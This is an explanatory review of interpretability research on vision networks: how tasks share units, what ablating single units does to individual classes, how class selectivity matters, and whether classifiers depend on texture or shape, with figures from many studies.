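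As Scholte and colleagues had predicted, units in layers two to five contributed much more equally to both tasks in the related network than in the unrelated one. They had also predicted that even unrelated tasks would share the first layer, with its simple edge and colour filters, and would separate gradually after that. The tasks did separate towards the output, though every layer kept some units that contributed to both. But in the unrelated network, the tasks shared less of the first layer than expected. They suggest that recognising letters requires little more than horizontal and vertical lines, which would leave most first-layer filters to the object task.

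The two pairs of tasks are close to opposite extremes. The fine class determines the coarse class, since a poodle is always a dog, whereas the letters were unrelated to the photograph. Most pairs that engineers combine in practice, such as outlining objects and estimating depth, are somewhere in between. The comparison also uses only one network of each kind and relies on a coloured chart of contributions, which gives no single figure for the amount of sharing. Many units contributed mainly to the fine classes, perhaps because telling 234 classes apart takes more units than telling 15 apart.

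Scholte and colleagues didn't identify what the units responded to. Detecting fur and feathers helps with naming animals but not with reading letters, so the texture units in the unrelated network probably served mostly the object task. This is a guess, as texture units could equally have helped separate the letters from the background.

More recent work on larger models found both task-specific and shared units. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) studied LLaVA and Qwen, which take pictures and text as input. They tested the models on four tasks using the same pictures: answering questions, reading text, writing captions and matching pictures with text. For each task, they found the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) that mattered most. They then ranked neurons by how much each neuron's support for the right answer fell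 when these heads were disrupted. Some top neurons were specific to one task, while others were common to several. The common ones were more important overall, particularly those that also helped with answering questions. However, these neurons help to choose the model's next word, which is a very different function from detecting stripes in an image.

### Classification, segmentation and depth

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked at more typical vision tasks. It compared what three read-outs use from the same frozen backbone, DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. One read-out named the object in a picture, one divided the picture into labelled regions (segmentation) and one estimated depth.

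Fel and colleagues compared the read-outs using a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,000 directions. It represents the 768 activations of each image patch with only eight of these directions and captures over 88% of the activations' variation. The researchers required each direction to be a blend of activations that real images produce, so that different training runs would yield similar dictionaries.

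The read-outs are linear, so their outputs can be rewritten in terms of the dictionary. Let $A$ be the activations, with one row per patch, $Z$ the activations of the dictionary entries, $D$ the entries' directions and $W$ the read-out's weights. Since $A\approx ZD$,

$$Y=AW^{\top}\approx ZDW^{\top}=ZW',\qquad\text{where } W'=DW^{\top}.$$

The weight $W'_{jo}$ is how much output $o$ rises when the activation of entry $j$ rises by 1. Fel and colleagues multiply it by the entry's mean activation to get the entry's importance, $\mathbb{E}(Z_j)\,W'_{jo}$. An entry with a weight of 5 and a mean activation of 0.01 scores 0.05, as does an entry with a weight of 0.5 and a mean activation of 0.1. An entry can therefore get a low score even if it determines the answer in the few pictures where it is active.

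According to Fel and colleagues, the three tasks use different entries, "often with minimal overlap". Classification uses the widest range. Its most important entries include detectors for objects and their parts, and others that are active only when the object is in the picture, and then everywhere except on the object. For segmentation, the top 50 entries are all active along outlines and boundaries. The top 100 entries for each task have more similar directions than randomly chosen entries do, so each task seems to concentrate on its own part of the dictionary.

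Depth estimation uses texture among other cues. Fel and colleagues altered pictures in five ways, including blurring them and warping their geometry, and recorded how the 100 most important depth entries reacted. The entries fell into three main families. The first responds to perspective cues such as converging lines, and the second to shadows and soft shading. The third responds to abrupt changes in fine detail, for example where a heavily textured region meets a smooth one.

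The third family is only loosely based on texture. Its entries respond to a change in the amount of detail, possibly equally for gravel and grass. Fel and colleagues compare them to detectors for out-of-focus backgrounds, where the change comes from the camera rather than any surface. They therefore differ from detectors for stripes or fur, and these results don't show whether depth estimation relies on stripe or fur detectors. Many entries reacted to several of the alterations, so the families aren't sharply separate.

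The claim of minimal overlap is less certain than it sounds. Its main support is a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, coloured by importance for each task, which doesn't give the number of entries the tasks share. Fel and colleagues also point out that classification may use more of the dictionary simply because its read-out has more outputs. The fine classes may have had the same advantage in Scholte and colleagues' networks.

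Sparse autoencoders can also make the overlap look smaller than it is, because they tend to split a concept into several entries, as Mencattini and colleagues found for grass. If one entry detects the middle of a lawn and another its edge, classification might rely mostly on the first and segmentation on the second. The two tasks would then share no entry, even though both depended on detecting grass.

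Separate entries can also depend on the same units. Fel and colleagues found that each direction is spread over many of the 768 activations. Switching off one unit would therefore alter many entries, probably including some that matter for different tasks.

Finally, the score assigns importance without removing anything. For a linear read-out, it correctly predicts how much deleting an entry from the final activations would change an output on average. But outputs can change without any loss of accuracy. If deleting an entry lowered the scores of all classes equally, every answer would stay the same.

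### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of layer. Fel and colleagues analysed the backbone's final activations, where previous work suggests specialisation should be greatest. The same earlier layers produce all of their entries, so the three tasks could share most of their processing and still use different features at the end.

How much two tasks share also depends on how related they are. Classifying coarse and fine categories uses many of the same detectors, while recognizing objects and recognizing pasted letters have fewer in common. Features learned for natural things transfer poorly to man-made ones. There is no agreed measure of relatedness, so it's hard to predict how much a pair such as classification and depth estimation will share.

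The methods also measure different things. Copying layers tests whether a task can use another task's features when it has no alternative, whereas Scholte and colleagues measured how much each task actually uses the features in a network trained on both. A network that reads letters could perhaps work well with first-layer filters copied from an object network without using most of them. That would explain how first layers can transfer almost perfectly even though the network trained on unrelated tasks showed limited sharing in its first layer.

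We should also expect to find less sharing between tasks when the network is divided into smaller parts. Every task that runs on a backbone uses all of its layers, but only some of their units, and perhaps very few of 32,000 dictionary entries. Evidence about units is therefore the most relevant to anyone planning to remove single units, and Scholte and colleagues' experiment comes closer to providing it than the analysis of DINOv2 does.

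### The same feature in separate networks

Researchers also call a feature shared, or universal, when it appears in several separately trained networks. If two networks each have a grass detector, removing it from one doesn't affect the other. Removing a detector causes side effects only when several tasks or classes depend on it.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features of this kind in three transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, and a ViT trained to name ImageNet's classes. They trained one autoencoder with 6,144 entries for all three, giving each network its own set of directions. For each entry, they worked out the share $p_i$ of its activations that came from network $i$ and computed

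$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i.$$

The result is 1 if the entry is active equally often in all three networks and 0 if it is active in only one. Over 1,000 entries scored near 1, where the distribution peaked. A second group scored around 0.6, close to the 0.63 an entry would get if its activations were divided evenly between two networks.

The common entries included colours, curves and textures such as brown grass. An entry can be active equally often in all three networks but on different patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often it was active on the same patch in all three. For roughly the first 100 entries, 50% to 80% of activations coincided in this way, and the proportion declined after that. Training favours such agreement, because an entry that helps to rebuild the activations of all three networks reduces the error more than one that helps with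 fewer. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each network, only 23% to 38% of the universal entries had a close match in that network's autoencoder.

Some entries were active only in DINOv2, including several for converging lines and other signs of depth. These depth entries resemble the perspective family that Fel and colleagues found, so a feature may well be important for a task without appearing in other networks. A texture that appears in all three networks is a plausible candidate for use across tasks, since it arose under three kinds of training, but each network could still use it for only one task.

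## What happens to one classifier when a unit is removed?

Switching off one unit in a classifier usually lowers its overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the few classes that depend on the unit can lose far more. This matters for shared detectors because an average over hundreds of classes can hide serious damage to several of them. Researchers discovered these uneven losses during a dispute that began in 2018 over whether a network needs units that respond mainly to one class.

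### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether highly class-selective units, which people often single out when explaining a network, are more important than other units. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$s=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all the other classes. For a channel, they first averaged the activation map. The index is 0 if the unit's mean activation is the same for every class, and 1 if only one class activates it.

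A unit can score high even when many classes activate it. Suppose a stripe unit has a mean activation of 1 on 50 of 1,000 classes and 0 on the rest. Then $\mu_{-\max}$ is 49/999, or about 0.05, and the index is 0.91. The index also doesn't measure how strongly the unit activates. A unit that averages 0.01 on one class and 0 on all others scores 1, while a unit that averages 10 on one class and 2 on the others scores only 0.67.

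Morcos and colleagues tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the test loss rose over all classes together. The loss measures error and also takes the network's confidence into account. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* that the least damaging method varies from model to model, so zero isn't always the least harmful value.

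Selective units were no more important than others. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, so more selective units tended to matter less in the CIFAR-10 network. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. The results were similar with mutual information, which also counts a unit's information about several classes. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that explaining a network through them could be misleading. They did not test selectivity for features such as stripes, so their result doesn't directly apply to texture detectors.

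### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of place. They then removed one unit at a time and measured accuracy on each class, using 50 test images per class for ImageNet and 200 for Places.

The bed unit is in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on places. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell 23 points on "youth hostel" and 15 points on "bedroom".

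These figures are consistent because the overall drop is the average of the class drops. An average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to 0.2 × 365 = 73 points. Youth hostel and bedroom account for 38 of these, about half, leaving an average of 0.1 points for each of the other 363 classes. The total is approximate because the accuracies are rounded. The true average drop could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the sum from about 37 to 110. The total is also a net figure, since gains in some classes offset losses in others.

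Removing other units did even more damage. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered the score for "waterfall" by 50 points, and the scores for "fountain" and "hot spring" also fell. In the AlexNet trained on objects, removing a unit for trade signs on a white background mainly harmed "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". It would be hard to guess from their names that these classes share a detector.

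In the AlexNet trained on places, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. But for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because one of them may do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random mixtures of units instead of single ones. The worst-hit class, picked the same way, lost less accuracy, so chance doesn't explain the damage from single units.

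The two groups' results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that selective units mattered less than others for overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to reduce accuracy on the class it affected most.

Selectivity is less reliable for predicting which class will lose the most accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict that class from a unit's selectivity for each class, using three copies of AlexNet, and tested it on two others. It was right for only 38% of units, though this is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

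Removing a unit slightly improved recognition of some classes. This can happen because classes compete for the highest score, so lowering one class's score can correct the classification of pictures the network had wrongly assigned to it. Zhou and colleagues saw no meaningful connection between the improved classes and the removed unit. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar result for sound, where switching off 26 neurons shared by "classical" and "jazz" improved recognition of country and pop music.

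The damage from removing a single unit also depends on how the network was trained. With batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, the worst-hit class lost less accuracy in every layer Zhou and colleagues examined. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the damage from removing units there, but increased the damage from removing units in the layer before. A small loss from removing one unit may therefore mean that the network has spread the same information over many units.

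### Removing several units

Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, removing five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

Bau and colleagues did a similar experiment on their place-recognition network, VGG-16. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much each mattered for one class. They ranked the units on training images and measured the damage from removing them on separate images, to avoid choosing units that only seemed important by chance. For "ski resort", the top four units detected snow, mountains, trees and houses.

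| Units kept in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against all other classes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two columns come from different tests. The ski resort column gives balanced accuracy, as in the test of the airplane unit, so guessing scores 50%. The network therefore loses almost all of its advantage over guessing when its accuracy falls from 81.4% to 53.5%. In the other column's test, the network has to choose among all 365 classes.

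Zhou and colleagues' class accuracies come from the harder kind of test, in which chance is close to zero, so their 28-point loss can't be compared directly with Bau and colleagues' 17-point loss from four units. Bau and colleagues' score averages accuracy on ski resorts with accuracy on other places. If VGG-16 almost never calls another place a ski resort, the second accuracy is close to 100%, and a score of 81.4% means that the network recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Likewise, 64.0% corresponds to 28% of ski resorts and 53.5% to only 7%.

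Ski resort is typical of the classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class left 53.0% accuracy on that class, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

Other classes must have lost accuracy when Bau and colleagues removed the ski resort units, although they report that all-class accuracy hardly changed. It fell from 53.3% to 52.6%, which adds up to about 0.7 × 365 = 256 points over all classes. Ski resort can have lost at most 100 of these, by going from perfect accuracy to zero, so the other 364 classes lost at least 156 points between them. Their share is more than half even with the largest possible rounding error. The loss could be small in almost every class or large in a few, such as other snowy places, and the published averages don't show which.

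The network with only 20 units left also shows that classes share units. Its 2.1% accuracy is equivalent to getting between seven and eight of the 365 classes entirely right. Ski resort can account for only one of those, so the same 20 units must also have helped with other classes.

### Units with a clear meaning tend to serve many classes

Some sharing is unavoidable because the layer has only 512 units for 365 classes. Taking the top four units for each class gives 1,460 selections, so the average unit is in the top four for almost three classes. Taking the top 20 raises that average to about 14.

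Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important, and compared this count with how well the unit matched a human concept, measured by IoU. Units important to many classes matched best, while those important to one class or none were harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They found that a unit's class selectivity predicted how much removing it damaged the most affected class better than its match with a concept did. They took this to mean that units with a recognisable concept spread their contribution over many classes.

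Units with clear labels, such as "snow" or "tree", are natural targets for anyone who wants to remove a particular concept, and they are also more likely than average to be important for other classes.

The same may plausibly apply to texture detectors, since wood and grass appear in many kinds of place, but Bau and colleagues' list of concepts left out textures. Their finding could also partly reflect how common and how large the concepts are. Trees appear in many places, so a tree unit is useful to many classes, and they fill large parts of a picture, which may make a high IoU easier to reach. A detector for a rare texture might therefore be clear but useful to only one class.

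### Does a network need selective units?

Removing a unit shows whether a trained network relies on it, but not whether the network had to learn a unit of that kind. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made this objection to the earlier experiments in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They added that a network may keep several copies of an important detector, so removing one copy does little harm and makes the detector look unimportant.

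They therefore controlled selectivity during training. To the usual classification loss they added the average selectivity $\bar s$ of the network's units:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\bar s.$$

Training minimises this total, so a positive $\alpha$ encourages selective units and a negative $\alpha$ discourages them. In ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an $\alpha$ of −1 lowered the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy was still at its original level when selectivity had fallen to 0.12. In ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. In ResNet-18, accuracy fell to about 25% at the highest $\alpha$.

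A network could get around this penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations in each layer and found that these generally became less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where selective combinations remained however strong the penalty was. The large damage to single classes that Zhou et al. and Bau et al. found was also in the last convolutional layer. Class information may be unavoidable so close to the output, even if no single unit has to represent it.

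The experiment shows that a network can do well with units that respond to many classes. It doesn't contradict the results of removing units, because an ordinary network has selective units and its later layers depend on them.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the importance of selective units depends on the layer. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and switched off channels in each of its four main stages, either at random or starting with the most selective. Losing the selective channels did less damage than losing random ones in the first three stages, but more in the last. This helps explain the dispute, since Morcos and colleagues' negative correlation came mainly from early layers.

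Selective units in the early stages of the network seem to be left over from the start of training. Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and then fell within a few passes, except in the last stage, where it stayed high. Removing selective units did more damage during this peak than later. Suppressing selectivity from the start of training reduced the network's final accuracy, but suppressing it after the first pass had almost no effect.

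The number of units removed can also change the result. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed the weak role of selectivity when they removed single units, but found signs of a mild benefit from selectivity when they removed many.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the units in each layer of AlexNet into 16 equal groups, based on how much more they responded to a given class than to others and on their average activation across all images. They then switched off one group at a time and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 answers.

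Removing the group of units that was both the most selective and the most active did by far the most damage. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, it pushed "bookcase" down by almost 300 places, while "junco", a small bird, fell by no more than 60 places in any layer. Removing the corresponding group also did the most damage in VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, although some other groups mattered as well in the last two. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only a weak effect of selectivity because they averaged over active and inactive units. Such averaging would follow naturally from using Morcos and colleagues' index, which can give a barely active unit a perfect score.

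Hayne and colleagues also trained linear probes on each group. A probe could recognise a class well from units that responded more to other classes, yet removing these units did not harm the network's recognition of that class. The network therefore does not always use the information that a probe can find in its units.

Nearly all of this work is about selectivity for classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite an exception, Ukita (2018), in which removing units that responded strongly to edges of a particular orientation harmed accuracy more than removing units with little orientation preference. Oriented edges are more like textures than classes are, so the weak role of class selectivity in early layers is no reason to think texture detectors there are dispensable.

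### Removing detectors for faces and scenes

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) removed units selective for a broad kind of content that didn't match any single class. They trained an AlexNet without labels and used a separate set of pictures to find the units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. Then they froze the network and trained a read-out on its activations to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On average, the read-out's top five answers included the right class 61.5% of the time.

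Switching off the face units throughout the network lowered this figure by an average of 53.2 points for the ten most affected classes. ImageNet has no "face" class, but the most affected classes included dog breeds and things often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. When the scene units were switched off instead, the figure for the same ten classes rose by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten classes on one set of images and measured the loss on another, so the result isn't due to picking classes that happened to do badly on one set. Removing random groups of units of the same size didn't concentrate the losses in particular classes in this way.

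The more strongly a class activated a group of units before the removal, the more accuracy it tended to lose. The correlation between activation and the change in accuracy averaged −0.57, so activation accounts for about a third of the variation between classes. Measuring a unit's activation on every class is therefore a sensible first check for side effects, but it can't replace testing the classes after the removal.

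### Transformers

Removal experiments on vision transformers give broadly similar results. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing sets of connected neurons identified for a concept lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random neurons. *ReMem* (2025) reports that when a single neuron near a transformer's output is zeroed, the affected images mostly group by class. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) finds that certain neurons in each layer contribute more to particular classes.

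In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) looked directly at the damage to other classes. They used a transformer that recognises the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which form 20 groups such as "fish" and "insects". For each group, they selected neurons by comparing their activity on that group's pictures with their activity on the whole dataset, and removed enough of them to cut the group's accuracy by a chosen amount.

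Related groups tended to lose accuracy together, such as fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles, or insects and other invertebrates. Removing the neurons for one group could harm a second group more than removing the second group's neurons harmed the first. The damage was much less specific to the target group when Pochinkov and colleagues aimed for an 80% loss instead of 50%. They think this is because the attention layers, which they left intact, still supplied a strong signal about the target.

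Pochinkov and colleagues selected an average of 12.5% of the neurons for each of the twenty groups. These selections add up to two and a half times the number of neurons studied, so many neurons must have been selected for more than one group. This overlap doesn't prove that training produced shared detectors, since they found a similar pattern in a transformer with random weights, presumably because similar pictures activate similar neurons even without training. Training did increase the overlap between some related groups, such as the two groups of vehicles.

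Single neurons may behave differently in larger models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons with closely matching activations in separately trained vision models of up to five billion parameters. When the total number of neurons grew tenfold, matching neurons increased only about three- to fivefold. A language model judged whether each neuron responded to one coherent visual feature, based on the 20 images that activated it most. In larger models, more of the matching neurons passed this test, but fewer of the others did.

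If this also holds for what the neurons do, removing a matching neuron from a large model should affect one recognisable feature, while removing most other neurons should affect several unrelated ones. Dravid and colleagues didn't remove any neurons, so this is still a prediction. Even a neuron that responds only to fur could be important for recognising every furry animal among the model's classes.

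## Does removing texture detectors in particular do wide damage?

In the closest test of this question, Islam and colleagues switched off the 300 units most sensitive to texture in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the network's performance on two tasks got worse. But switching off 300 units of other kinds did about as much damage, so the experiment is weak evidence that removing texture units is especially harmful. The evidence that image classifiers use texture is stronger, though they probably depend on it less than many researchers thought in 2018.

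### Switching off 300 units

Islam and colleagues froze the network and trained two read-outs on the 2,048 units of its last stage. They used PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with labelled regions for 20 kinds of object. One read-out only had to separate objects from the background, which tests whether it can recover their outlines. The other also had to name the class of every pixel. The score for both is the IoU of the predicted and labelled regions, averaged over the classes.

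They then used the image pairs to rank the units by their sensitivity to texture, and again by their sensitivity to shape. They set the top 100, 200 or 300 units of a ranking to zero and tested the read-outs again, without retraining anything. They did the same with units from the residual (everything else). These are the scores with 300 units removed:

| Units removed | Outlines | Loss | Classes per pixel | Loss |
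|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | – | 50.9 | – |
| 300 texture units | 66.3 | 4.3 | 37.6 | 13.3 |
| 300 shape units | 61.6 | 9.0 | 38.0 | 12.9 |
| 300 residual units | 62.9 | 7.7 | 40.0 | 10.9 |

Removing texture units lowered the class score by three times as many points as the outline score, partly because the trained network had a larger advantage to lose on classes. A read-out trained on a ResNet-50 with random weights scores 48.0 on outlines and 6.1 on classes, which is 22.6 and 44.8 points below the trained network. Removing the texture units eliminated 19% of the trained network's advantage on outlines and 30% of its advantage on classes. For the shape units, the figures are 40% and 29%. Texture units therefore seem to matter more for naming an object than for outlining it, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

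Islam and colleagues conclude that texture and shape are the two most important things for a network to encode, because removing residual units did less harm. Removing them did less harm to the class scores, but the gap between texture and residual units is only 2.4 points. On outlines, removing residual units did more harm than removing texture units, whether they removed 100, 200 or 300. The conclusion also refers to image classification, but they didn't test the network's ImageNet accuracy after the removals.

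Removing any 300 units, 15% of the layer, would probably do some damage, but Islam and colleagues report no control with random units and no error bars. A second network scored slightly better on outlines after losing 300 shape units than after losing 200 (58.6 against 57.3), so differences of about a point may be noise. The texture and shape rows differ by only 0.4 points. But removing texture units hurt the class scores most at all three sizes, which would be somewhat unlikely if texture units were no different from the rest.

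The three removals are also hard to compare because the groups differ in size. By rough estimates from image pairs, 300 units are 43% of the network's texture share, 86% of its shape share and 30% of the residual. Most of the texture share was therefore still working, and removing all of it might do much more damage. A unit can also rank high for both texture and shape, and the paper doesn't give the overlap between the two lists. It doesn't explain how it ranked the residual units either, which have no image pairs of their own.

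The second network was a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, in which texture doesn't help identify the object. Islam and colleagues argue that it relies more on its shape units, because removing 300 of them lowered its score on classes by 27.9 points, compared with 12.9 in the ordinary network. However, its score also fell about twice as much as the ordinary network's when they removed texture units (25.8 points) or residual units (23.6).

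A difference in read-outs may explain this. The ordinary network's starting scores match those the paper gives elsewhere for a read-out with one convolutional layer, while the second network's match those for a read-out with three. With three layers, the ordinary network would have started from 79.8 and 61.6. The larger read-out may be more sensitive to missing units, so the two networks' losses aren't comparable. Within the second network, removing texture units lowered the outline score more (to 55.0) than removing shape units did (to 58.6), the opposite of what one would expect from a network that relies on shape.

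It is unclear how wide the damage was. The two tasks overlap heavily, since a read-out can't label every pixel correctly without getting the outlines right. The scores are also averages over classes, so losses could be severe in a few classes without showing in the scores, as with Zhou and colleagues' bed unit.

### Keeping only the texture units

Islam and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the top few per cent of texture or shape units, setting all the others to zero and training new read-outs on the units that remained. In the ordinary network, read-outs trained on texture units performed better than those trained on the same number of shape units, while shape units gave better results in the network trained on repainted pictures.

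Several groups of units may carry information about outlines, which would explain both this result and the removals, in which the ordinary network's outlines suffered least from the loss of texture units. A new read-out could then find outlines in the texture units alone, and the old read-out could still get them from other units when the texture units are gone. Removing units shows whether the existing read-out needs them, but testing whether they are enough for a task requires keeping only those units.

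### How much classifiers depend on texture

Removing texture detectors should do little harm to a network that hardly uses texture, unless the detectors also have other functions. For several years, researchers mostly believed that convolutional networks used texture heavily. In Geirhos and colleagues' test with mixed pictures, such as the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 and three other networks favoured texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, texture accounted for 82.8% with VGG-16, 68.8% with GoogLeNet and 57.1% with AlexNet.

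They also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five answers for 92.9% of normal pictures but only 16.4% of repainted ones. After training on repainted pictures, the same design reached 79.0% on them and 82.6% on normal pictures. A network can therefore learn to recognize objects without their original texture, but an ordinary one can't do so without further training. The drop to 16.4% probably overstates how much the ordinary network depends on texture, because repainting adds a misleading texture as well as removing the original.

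Networks that favour texture still carry much information about shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained linear read-outs on frozen networks to identify either the shape or the texture in the mixed pictures, with 16 possible answers for each. The read-outs identified 77.9% of shapes and 65.6% of textures from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures from ResNet-50's. Accuracy on shape fell in the layers closer to the output.

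If somebody removed the texture detectors from such a network, a new read-out could probably still recognise many objects by shape. The original output layers might do much worse, because they have learned to give texture more weight than shape. That weight depends largely on the training pictures. Hermann and colleagues raised the share of shape answers in ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 62.2% by distorting colours, adding blur and noise, cropping less aggressively and training for longer. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

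Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that the mixed pictures measure dependence at all. A network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues even if it doesn't need that cue. The borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the picture than shape did. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) supports the point about backgrounds. Every model it tested gave more shape answers as the background texture was faded out, although an ordinary ResNet-50 preferred shape only slightly even on a plain white background.

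Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in normal photographs of 16 kinds of object. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges reduced texture. Cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted shape, with a 3×3 grid for overall shape and a 6×6 grid for local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained:

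| | Texture reduced | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on pictures with text | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. The figures for reduced texture are somewhat inflated, because most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 24% when local shape was disrupted.

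The comparison is also uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A Gaussian blur left 35% of the texture but also removed a third of the shape, so stronger filters don't solve the problem. Shuffling also draws artificial lines between the pieces. With an 8×8 grid, adding the lines without moving the pieces lowered ResNet-50's score to 0.54, compared with 0.07 for the full shuffle. Local shape is clearly important, but we can't tell from these numbers how many times more important it is than texture.

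A newer benchmark puts the two cues about level. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture the mixed pictures contained. They built a new set in which each picture shows a single cue, with ten classes that have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, and ten that have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses. If the correct class is in place $r$ in the network's ranking of all its answers, the picture scores $1/r$. With $S$ and $T$ as the average scores on shape and texture pictures, the preference for texture is

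$$\frac{T}{S+T}.$$

This was 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the mixed pictures. So the network recognises the two cues about equally well when each appears alone in a class chosen to suit it. The score doesn't measure how much each cue contributes in an ordinary photograph. But among 32 ResNet-50s trained differently, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to recognise both cues better, which suggests that texture is useful even to good classifiers.

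Classes also differ in how much they depend on texture. Burgert and colleagues list stingrays, bath towels and Chesapeake Bay retrievers among the most dependent. In networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs, reducing texture substantially hurt performance on all five datasets, perhaps because fields and residential areas have a typical pattern rather than a typical outline. Removing texture detectors is most likely to harm classes like these, though nobody seems to have tested this by switching the detectors off.

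### Texture in the picture and texture in the network

Removing texture from pictures is a different test from removing texture units. In the toy network with one stripe unit, blurring the stripes out of a picture of a zebra changes the answer to "horse", just as switching off the unit does. But the blurring doesn't alter pictures of pedestrian crossings, so the network can still recognise them.

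In a real network, filtering a picture also changes what the edge and shape detectors receive, but all the units keep working, so the network can use whatever cues are left. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) shows this in models that take both pictures and text. Without any change to the models, adding noise to hide the texture in mixed pictures raised the share of shape answers to as much as 89.5%, and shuffling pieces of the pictures lowered it to 8.4%. However, heavily altered pictures are unlike anything in the training set, and some of the lost accuracy may come from that unfamiliarity. Networks also did badly on silhouettes and line drawings, possibly for the same reason, which is partly why Geirhos and colleagues turned to mixed pictures.

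Switching off a texture unit leaves the picture intact but removes everything the unit contributes, including any information about shape. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) found signs that the same units carry both texture and shape information. In trained versions of AlexNet and VGG-16, they kept each channel's strongest 10% or 20% of responses across the picture and set the rest to zero. Both networks then gave a much larger share of shape answers on the mixed pictures, at least as large as the share for some of the best transformers. Pictures they generated to match only the weaker responses had texture but little structure.

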